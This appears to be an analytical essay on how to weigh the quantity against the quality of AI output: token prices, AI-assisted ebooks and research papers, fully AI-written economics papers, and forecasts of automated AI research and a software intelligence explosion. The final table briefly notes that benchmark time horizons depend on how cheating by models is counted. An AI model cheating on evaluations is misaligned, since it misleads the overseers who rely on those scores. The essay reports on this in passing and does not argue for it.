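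*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports widely different prices for models of similar ability on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. Two equally good models could therefore have very different shares.

The JetBrains data show roughly how wordiness can inflate a model's share of tokens. A new model arrived during the study and accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks. Weeks on this model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. If each task took 45% more tokens, the model's 45% share of tokens would correspond to only 36% of tasks. This is a rough illustration, because engineers may have given the new model harder work. Most of the tokens were also input, not output. The median request sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back, largely because the agents sent earlier material again at every step.

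### Price per token and price per task

Developers of AI models usually quote prices per million tokens, but a user wants to know the price of a finished task. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the user repeats failed attempts, the expected price is

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt/success rate

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. A newer one costs $2 per million, uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. The newer model costs one-fifth as much per token but twice as much per attempt (4 cents rather than 2). It costs slightly less per completed task (4.4 cents rather than 5).

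Using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens from an agent's tool results. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the price of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its price per token, then estimated how the total for a fixed score changed over time. Among models that offered the best combinations of price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. When all models were included, it fell almost half as fast.

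Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. A company that always uses the newest model therefore sees prices rise, even as last year's level of performance gets cheaper. Growing use also raises costs. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*).

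Zhu finds a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on many benchmarks, the study estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year, because the improvement came mainly from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Zhu's estimate differs from that of Gundlach and colleagues partly because they followed the cheapest ways to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

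Zhu can't establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task declined. The estimates are compatible with a fall, no change or a rise, and they don't show whether the price per task moved differently from the price per token. The token counts are the weak point because they come from measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The data therefore can't show whether a model's token use changed over time.

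This isn't evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, so Zhu concludes that the data can't test this larger estimate.

Zhu's capability scale ranks models almost identically with or without six benchmarks that may have been in their training data (the correlation is 0.998). But removing those benchmarks roughly halves the estimated contribution of better models to the price decline under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. Two measures can therefore produce nearly the same ranking and still differ on how much better one model is than another, which a buyer needs to know when the better model costs more.

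## AI-assisted books and research papers

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) study the roughly ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Figures in an earlier version of the paper imply that the top tenth of each month's releases in a category attract about 90% of all reader ratings. When a few books hold most of the value, the number of books, their average quality and the quality of the best ones can move in different directions. Research papers raise the same problem, and judging them takes an expert.

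### Three times as many ebooks

About 100,000 new ebooks appeared on Amazon each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Nine times as many new travel ebooks appeared in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. To find out whether people read the new books, Reimers and Waldfogel took a random sample of about 330,000 titles and counted each one's reader ratings, adjusting for how long it had been on sale. Rating counts correlate reasonably well with sales, at about 0.6 seven months after publication. They measure popularity, so a romance with many readers outranks a scholarly history with few.

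They also ran an AI detector on previews of about 48,000 books. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but some in more than half of those from 2025. That share is close to what one would expect if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022.

Average popularity fell after 2022. It also fell at every percentile, so a book that did better than 90% of its competitors had fewer readers than such a book used to have. But the 90th percentile of 3,000 books is the 300th-best book, and the 90th percentile of 1,000 is the 100th-best. Comparing books at the same rank gives a different result. The top 200 books in each category and month were no more popular in categories that grew faster, while books further down were. Beyond rank 600, a doubling of releases went with about 2.3 times as many ratings at the same rank. AI therefore seems to have added many moderately popular books without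 improving the most popular ones. (App stores had a similar surge in releases, with little extra use.)

Books with detected AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. Much of this gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35–40% as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. In a separate set of eight narrow categories, authors who debuted after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. Established authors have published more since 2024, so the newcomers don't appear to have driven them out.

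Ranking authors by number of titles would be a serious mistake here. Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who had debuted in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in the eight categories. One had 456 titles with a total of 37 reader ratings, and the other 35 authors had no ratings.

### Why more books can mean better or worse bestsellers

If AI let people write more books of the usual quality, the best ones would get better, because more attempts give more chances of an exceptional book. If the additional books are worse on average, the effect on the best books depends on how much worse the additional ones are and how many there are. In the following example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group of books, and 1,000 books come out each month before AI.

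| Books in a month | Average quality | Expected number above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Typical quality of the best book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 159 | 23 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000, slightly worse | −0.2 | 345 | 42 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 3,000, much worse | −0.5 | 200 | 19 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| The original 1,000 plus 2,000 with an average of −0.75 | −0.5 | 239 | 29 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

In the second row, the average falls but the best book improves. The third row has more good books (above 1) but fewer excellent ones (above 2 or 3). Lowering the average by 0.5 reduces a book's chance of exceeding 1 by 58% and its chance of exceeding 3 by 83%. Tripling the number of books makes up for a reduction of up to two thirds, which is enough to offset the first reduction but not the second.

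Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate the idea with 200,000 books averaging 0 in quality and a million averaging −0.5. They say the 200th-best book is better in the larger group. But under the normal distribution, it is slightly worse there, at 3.04 instead of 3.09, and the larger group has better books only from about rank 740 down.

The last two rows of the table have the same number of books and the same average, but the last has about twice as many books above 3 because it still includes the original 1,000 books. Adding weaker books to them can't make the best one worse. The last row is probably the closest to what happened on Amazon, since the number and popularity of books without detected AI stayed about the same.

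### Small gains for readers

Economists measure the benefit to readers by consumer surplus, which is what the books are worth to them beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate it with a standard model of choice, in which surplus is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

Here δ is a book's appeal, which they infer from its ratings, and the sum runs over all books on offer. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more interchangeable books are to readers, and the less an additional book is worth.

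With a σ of 0.443, a value taken from earlier research, the AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure is 9.8% if σ is 0.25 and 3.2% if it is 0.75. All these gains are small for a market in which the number of new books tripled.

The model can't produce a loss from additional books, because each one adds a positive amount to the sum. It leaves out the time readers spend searching and the money they waste on books they regret buying. Star ratings help with both, but a reader who must look past hundreds of worthless travel guides could still be worse off than the model implies.

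The estimates have also changed a lot between versions of the study. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that language models could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the US research organisation that circulates the paper, reports that surplus rose by about 5% with the actual increase in books and would rise by about 10% at the peak rate of publication. If only the quality of books had changed, and not their number, surplus would have fallen by 13%. The latest version of the study, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest. The count of new books did not change between versions, so the uncertainty is about how much those books are worth.

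### More preprints and less informative prose

Scientists' output has risen too. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. They counted an author as an LLM adopter from the first paper that the detector flagged, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters.

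After adopting the models, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 60% on SSRN, for social science and law. It was larger for people who probably weren't native English speakers. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. Help with writing saves more time for people who write in a second language, so this pattern suggests that the models caused some of the increase.

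The size of the effect is less certain. An author can become an adopter only by posting a paper, which is more likely in a productive period, so some of the increase may be due to timing. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their data also end before reasoning models arrived, which can help with much more than writing.

They then tested whether sophisticated writing still indicated good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word, and quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where publication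 delays can't have affected the result.

Complex prose used to take skill and effort, and researchers who put these into their writing often put them into their research too. An editor short of time could therefore use the prose as a rough guide to the quality of the research. Once a model can polish any paper, we would expect the link between complex prose and good research to disappear. It may have reversed, because authors with weaker papers leave more of the writing to the model, which makes their prose more complex.

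Adopters' papers were worse in some respects, but they cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous papers, which suggests that adopters were finding sources they would otherwise have missed.

### Submissions to one journal

Preprint servers accept almost anything, so their counts include papers that no journal would publish. Journals have records of both submissions and decisions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report on *Organization Science*, a leading management journal that they help to edit. Submissions rose by 42% from the two years around ChatGPT's release to the following two years. All of the increase came from papers with AI text in the abstract, since the number without it fell.

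These results cover papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, grouped by how much AI text a detector found in the abstract. An invitation to revise usually comes before acceptance.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
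| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

Light use of AI made no significant difference to a paper's chances. Editors had to handle four times as many of the heavily AI-written papers to find one worth revising. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because about a third of the heavily AI-written papers sent out for review had no decision yet. If those papers do as well as the ones already decided, about 5% of the top group will receive an invitation to revise, compared with 13% of the bottom group.

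As with books, much of the difference comes from who wrote the papers. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use had no significant effect on the decision. Few authors are likely to have submitted both kinds of paper, so the comparison could have missed a real effect. Still, an editor can conclude only that papers with a lot of AI text are more often weak, not that AI made a particular paper worse.

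The two studies disagree about what the Flesch formula measures. Both find that AI text is harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues call this complexity, while Gartenberg and colleagues call it bad writing. At *Organization Science*, papers that were easier to read had a slightly better chance of passing the first screening, but on the preprint servers human authors did better with harder prose. A readability score is therefore a poor measure of quality unless someone has checked whether easier or harder prose is better in that field.

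Gartenberg and colleagues also looked for the pressure to publish that drives the laboratory models of bad science. Some business schools began publishing much more in a particular list of journals after a ranking based on that list appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, these schools increased their AI-assisted submissions more than similar schools did. The researchers say their measure of pressure is indirect, but the result fits the view that making writing easier has the most effect where employers count papers.

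Reviewers are also using AI, and heavily AI-written reviews cover theory more and data less than human reviews do. If that continues, acceptance decisions will become a weaker test of quality while the growing number of submissions makes them more necessary.

### 912 economics papers without a human author

All of these papers had human authors. In the APE project at the University of Zurich, language models do the whole job, from choosing a question about economic policy to collecting data and writing the paper. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compares 912 APE papers with 41 human-written papers from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The project also has a language model compare whole papers in pairs, and the human paper wins 83% of the time.

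Li scored ideas and execution separately. To score each idea, Li had a language model summarize the paper's abstract and introduction in 120–150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past papers and the prestige of the journals that published them, then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional". The average probability was 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers, a gap of 2.23 standard deviations.

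To measure execution, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper and scored it from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Human papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations. The AI papers were weakest at explaining why an effect occurs (3.32, against 4.20 for human papers). They did about as well as the human papers at testing whether a result holds when the analysis changes (3.91 against 3.98), which is largely routine.

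Only 7 of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) scored above the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers, or ten, would be above both medians if their two scores are unrelated. At its present rate, the AI system would need to write about 1,300 papers to produce ten. This might be a reasonable way to get good papers if each one is cheap, but somebody would have to find the ten. Some of the seven may also have scored well by luck, because picking the highest scores out of 912 favours papers that the judges overrated.

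The number of AI papers that count as successes depends heavily on the standard. There are 585 that pass on both measures when the bar is the lowest human scores, but 76 when it is the 25th percentile of human scores.

The AI papers also resemble each other. About 74% of them use difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. The project looks for policy changes to study, which favours this method. Li suggests that relying on it also limits the questions the system can study.

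### How far to trust the model judges

No human referee checked the scores, so the result depends on how accurate the judges are. The models that scored ideas were trained to predict which journals would publish a paper, and every human paper in the comparison came from a leading journal. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how closely a summary resembles what those journals tend to publish. Most of the training examples came from management research, not economics.

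Both idea models rate the human papers higher than the AI papers, but they differ on how good the AI papers are. The first model gives the AI papers an average probability of 30.9% of being exceptional, and the second gives 2.1%. Taken literally, these averages imply that the 912 AI papers contain about 280 exceptional ideas by the first model and 19 by the second. The first model also rated 30 of the 41 human papers as exceptional. Its instructions assign that grade to journals like the *American Economic Review*, which published only nine of them, and place the other journal one grade lower.

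The execution scores come from a single model that read the text of the papers. It could detect a missing test, but it couldn't check whether the code was correct or whether the data supported the reported numbers. If AI papers have more hidden errors of this kind, the true gap in execution is larger than 0.90. The project's tournament uses the same model as its judge, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

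Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas and 29% to execution. These figures are each gap's share of their sum (2.23/3.13 and 0.90/3.13). A less consistent judge adds random variation, which makes a gap look smaller in standard deviations, so the split could partly reflect which judge was less consistent. Human papers lead on both measures and in the tournament, so their ranking above AI papers is believable. Economists would need to confirm the exact sizes of the gaps and any count of excellent AI papers.

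### Engineering without an answer

Expert judgement is available on a much smaller scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers graded the agents' work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The graders had spent a long time on the same questions, so they were better placed than an ordinary reviewer to spot a superficial answer.

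The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, so they would look like capable researchers if measured by completed engineering work but not if measured by questions answered. This fits Li's finding that AI papers are closer to human ones in execution than in ideas, although these agents failed even when people supplied the questions. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. The graders also knew which work came from an AI and had their own answers in mind, so they may have undervalued a different approach.

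Mathematics avoids part of this difficulty when a program can check the proofs. A count of verified proofs is a count of correct results, unlike a count of economics papers. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, and the program can't determine whether the result is new or will be useful to other mathematicians. A system that proved a hundred minor lemmas would have a higher count than one that settled a single famous conjecture, and only mathematicians could judge that the second had done more.

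## The number of AI researchers and what each can do

A million copies of an AI system that proves minor lemmas might never settle a famous conjecture. Whether numbers can make up for skill matters a great deal in forecasts of automated AI research, because a company can run a huge number of copies of a model it has trained. Many of these forecasts assume that enough copies of a weaker system equal a stronger one.

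### Adding all researchers into one total

The assumption comes from a standard model of economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to earlier models in which growth speeds up as the research effort gets larger, because data from industrialised countries didn't show this. A version of the alternative for AI appears in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

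dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is total research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling R less than doubles the speed. A positive β means ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ/A^β. With fixed research effort, growth slows as A rises. For growth to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, which supplies the additional researchers. Better AI software could also supply them by letting the same computers run more copies. Progress would then accelerate if the number of copies grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

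R is a single total, so a researcher who is 50 times as productive as a student adds the same amount to it as 50 students. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Allowing for duplicated work doesn't solve this problem, because it only raises the number of students needed. If λ were 0.5 and applied only to the number of people, replacing the researcher would take 2,500 students instead of 50.

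### The case for counting copies

Eth and Davidson (2025) defend a model of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI software research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. If progress would then keep accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

They illustrate it with identical AI researchers whose progress is measured by the number of papers they write. Improvements reduce the computing power each researcher needs but never make a researcher better. The example starts with one researcher writing one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each requires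 only 1.5 times as many, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would then become infinite eight months from the start, though physical limits would prevent this.

Real AI systems also become more capable, and Eth and Davidson express these gains as an equivalent number of copies. They count software as having doubled when a capability improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

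They describe the conversion as a choice of units, but they also offer several reasons for treating number and ability together:

- The two are hard to separate in practice. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models can train the same model with less computing or a better one with the same amount.
- Efficiency is easier to measure. Eth and Davidson start from efficiency data in several fields, allow for improvements that the data miss, and arrive at a best guess for r of about 1 to 4.
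- The number of copies could make up for a poor exchange rate. Within a few years, the computers that train a leading model will probably be able to run many millions of copies of it. Even if each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.
- The relation between total effort and progress fits other technologies. Many products become cheaper by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and a similar model explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century while the number of researchers soared.

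The historical evidence supports the link between research effort and progress more strongly than the idea that more researchers can make up for less skill. Industries that doubled their research effort hired both strong and weak researchers, so their records don't show what would have happened with only weak ones. Eth and Davidson call much of the evidence speculative or indirect, and say that a mistake in this part could overturn their analysis.

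However, their starting point makes the simplification easier to defend. Once AI can do every research task, no task is beyond the copies, so the only question is how many copies a better system is worth. Before then, some tasks may be beyond any number of copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats more efficient algorithms as equivalent to a larger fleet of computers, but also refers to capabilities that no current model or group of agents can achieve, even with a very large computing budget. Larger fleets may help produce those capabilities by allowing larger training runs, which is different from running more copies of an existing model.

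### Efficiency and capability as separate measures

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI can do, so raising it increases the supply of AI labour. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Let L be the amount of human labour and X the amount of AI labour, measured in the work of equivalent researchers. If the company divides both among the tasks as well as possible, its research capacity is

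R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This applies as long as α is no higher than X/(L + X). Above that level, AI labour is spread so thinly across the tasks it can do that some people go back to working on them, and capacity is L + X.

As X grows, the AI term shrinks towards zero, just as the term for code did in the model of software releases. The human term remains and gives the ceiling on capacity with unlimited AI labour:

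L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do every task, α is 1 and capacity is always L + X, the sum of human and AI labour, as in Jones's model. The standard model therefore reasonably describes the fully automated research that Eth and Davidson consider, but not the period before it.

### A thousand weaker workers or ten better ones

This example assumes one unit of human labour and a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. A capacity of 1 is what the people would achieve without AI.

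| Share of tasks that AI can do | 10 units of AI labour | 100 units | 1,000 units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 32.5 | 52.1 | 62.0 |
| 95% | 11.0 | 91.4 | 515 | 2,168 |

A company with 1,000 units of AI labour that can do half the tasks has a capacity of 5.8, while one with 10 units that can do 80% of them has a capacity of 9.9. Ranking the two by the amount of AI labour would put them in the wrong order. Fewer than five units of the more capable system would match the 1,000 units of the weaker one.

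The first row also shows that no number of extra copies can match some small gains in ability. With 1,000 units, raising the share of tasks from 50% to 51% lifts capacity from 5.8 to 6.1, while unlimited labour at 50% gives only 5.9.

The amount of AI labour also limits how much greater capability can raise capacity. With 10 units of AI labour, capacity can't exceed 11 even if AI can do nearly every task. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 80% to 95% increases capacity almost tenfold with 1,000 units, but by only 11% with 10 units.

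The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from a model of AI's effects on the economy, and his simulations use values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the 1,000 weaker units have a capacity of about 20 and the 10 better ones about 10. The two workforces rank equally at a σ of about 0.72, and the larger one ranks higher above that. A forecaster who thinks people can easily work around the tasks AI can't do should therefore give more weight to the number of copies.

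Some evidence suggests that human skill still matters. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reports that coding agents aren't replacing expertise, because workers who understand a subject better get more good work from them. AI agents have also failed to answer research questions from unpublished papers despite completing all the engineering, which suggests that some essential tasks were still out of reach.

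### Whether progress is fast enough to sustain itself

Tadepalli then asks whether research would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed human staff. It would do so only if both efficiency and capability improved fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more work.

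Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Capability returns are the growth rate of the ceiling on capacity, also divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 means that doubling the total research ever done more than doubles efficiency or the ceiling.

Tadepalli combines four estimates into an efficiency growth factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. With these returns, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before if people and copies never duplicated each other's work.

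Capability is harder to observe because there is no public list of the research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given horizon. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and that capability returns are 3.45.

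To account for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | – | – | 49% |

In 37% of the draws, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because that figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

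The efficiency estimate is fragile. Half of its weight comes from the price data of Gundlach and colleagues, which alone would give returns of about 1.36. The lowest of the four estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing and would give about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

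The capability estimate looks safer, but it also rests on little data. The calculation of how much long work remains uses 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers the main estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. METR's horizon requires success only half the time, so a task can count as automated even if the model often fails at it. A stricter standard would reduce the share of tasks that AI can do today, but the returns depend on the growth rate, which was the same at 80% reliability.

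The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A million AI researchers with good ideas would make little progress if they had to wait months to test those ideas. Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around this by running smaller, better-designed experiments, but neither they nor Tadepalli can show how far that would work.

### Quality within a task

Tadepalli's model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task. If an AI gets better at a task it can already do, he counts this as higher efficiency, just as if the AI had become cheaper to run. An AI that does a task outstandingly well is then equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. He acknowledges that his objection to the standard model still applies here, but considers the assumption more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole.

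How acceptable it is to treat more systems as a substitute for better ones depends on the task. Ten adequate systems can probably clean ten times as much data as one. For choosing a research direction, ten adequate suggestions may be worth less than one excellent suggestion, unless somebody can recognise the best of the ten, as with repeated attempts at a maths problem. Tadepalli notes that his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is better than any person at choosing what to study, a scenario that some other forecasts emphasise.

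### Shares of code and shares of research

Data from AI companies could help to settle how much research AI now does, but the companies mostly publish figures of their own choosing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. These are the main figures about Anthropic:

| Measure | Figure | Type of measure | Who did the rating |
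|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | Count of accepted code | Nobody (company records) |
| Code per engineer | About 8 times the level of a few years ago | Count | Nobody (company records) |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Judgement of Claude's role | Anthropic's own models |
| Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily replace an entry-level researcher | No | Judgement of ability | Mainly 16 employees |
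| Pace of model improvement | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | Change in test scores | METR, with Anthropic's data |

The two code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The 80% figure covers only code that the company merged, so the code has passed some test of quality, but every line counts equally. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, explains why such a share can be misleading. Even if AI wrote 90% of the code, the author would expect engineers to be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. AI has written 90% of the code, but the total value is only 1.9 times that of the engineer's lines alone.

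More code also creates more work for reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Tadepalli's model predicts this when AI labour is plentiful for one task but people still have to do the next.

The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what Tadepalli calls capability. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September. It had been under 1% in February. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The weighting prevents thousands of trivial tasks from dominating the result. But the ratings measure who leads the work, not how good it is, and Anthropic used its own models to make them. It hasn't published the list of tasks or the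 individual ratings, so Tadepalli couldn't use them and nobody outside the company can check them.

If the 26% were the share of tasks that AI can do, Tadepalli's formula would cap research capacity at about 2.2 times what people achieve alone. This estimate is rough because the 26% overstates full automation, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and omits Claude's help with the rest of the work.

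Staff judgements have problems too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily automate entry-level research jobs. People who work with a model every day know things that a test can't measure, but with only 16 of them, a few different answers could change the conclusion. They also work for the company that has to act on that conclusion.

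### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

Even an accurate measure of staff productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI improves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive, but that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold gain and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, not 40 times. Working faster is also worth more than adding the equivalent number of people, because faster researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

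In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), models had improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

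METR found that growth in computing didn't explain the speed-up and attributed about 80% of it, again with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. That would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times the earlier pace. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Even 12 is far below the factor of 40 that Anthropic earlier estimated a doubling would require, so that estimate now looks too high.

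METR's figure is the most useful of these measures for judging the pace of progress, because it tracks how good the models are instead of how much code or research the company produces. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis from the company.

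A doubled pace doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, and Tadepalli's definition requires fixed staff and computing, which Anthropic didn't have. The result does make his calculation harder to update, because he measures research effort by the number of staff. That was reasonable while AI did little of the work, but headcount is now a much poorer measure of how much research a company does.

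## Scores that combine quantity and quality

Choosing one system requires a single ranking, which a score that combines quantity and quality can provide. Examples include the value formula, F1@K and the price per completed task. Each contains an exchange rate between more output and better output. This rate is explicit in the value formula, as the harm c that a bad output does, but in most scores it is implicit in a rule.

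A combined score is more trustworthy if a system can't raise it simply by producing more, if bad output lowers it, and if a modest change in its weights or threshold leaves the ranking intact. None of these methods passes all three tests:

| Method | Can volume raise the score? | Does bad output lower it? | Does the ranking survive a modest change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects that pass (Remote Labor Index) | Not by attempting more, but more computing per project can | No, a failure scores zero | Only where gaps are large |
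| Win rate against professionals (GDPval) | Not on a fixed set of tasks | Only as a loss, however harmful | It can depend on how ties count |
| Time horizon (METR) | Not on a fixed set of tasks | Only as a failure, however harmful | It can depend on the reliability level and on how cheating counts |
| Best output in each category (QD-score) | Yes, through more attempts | No | It can depend on where the quality scale starts |
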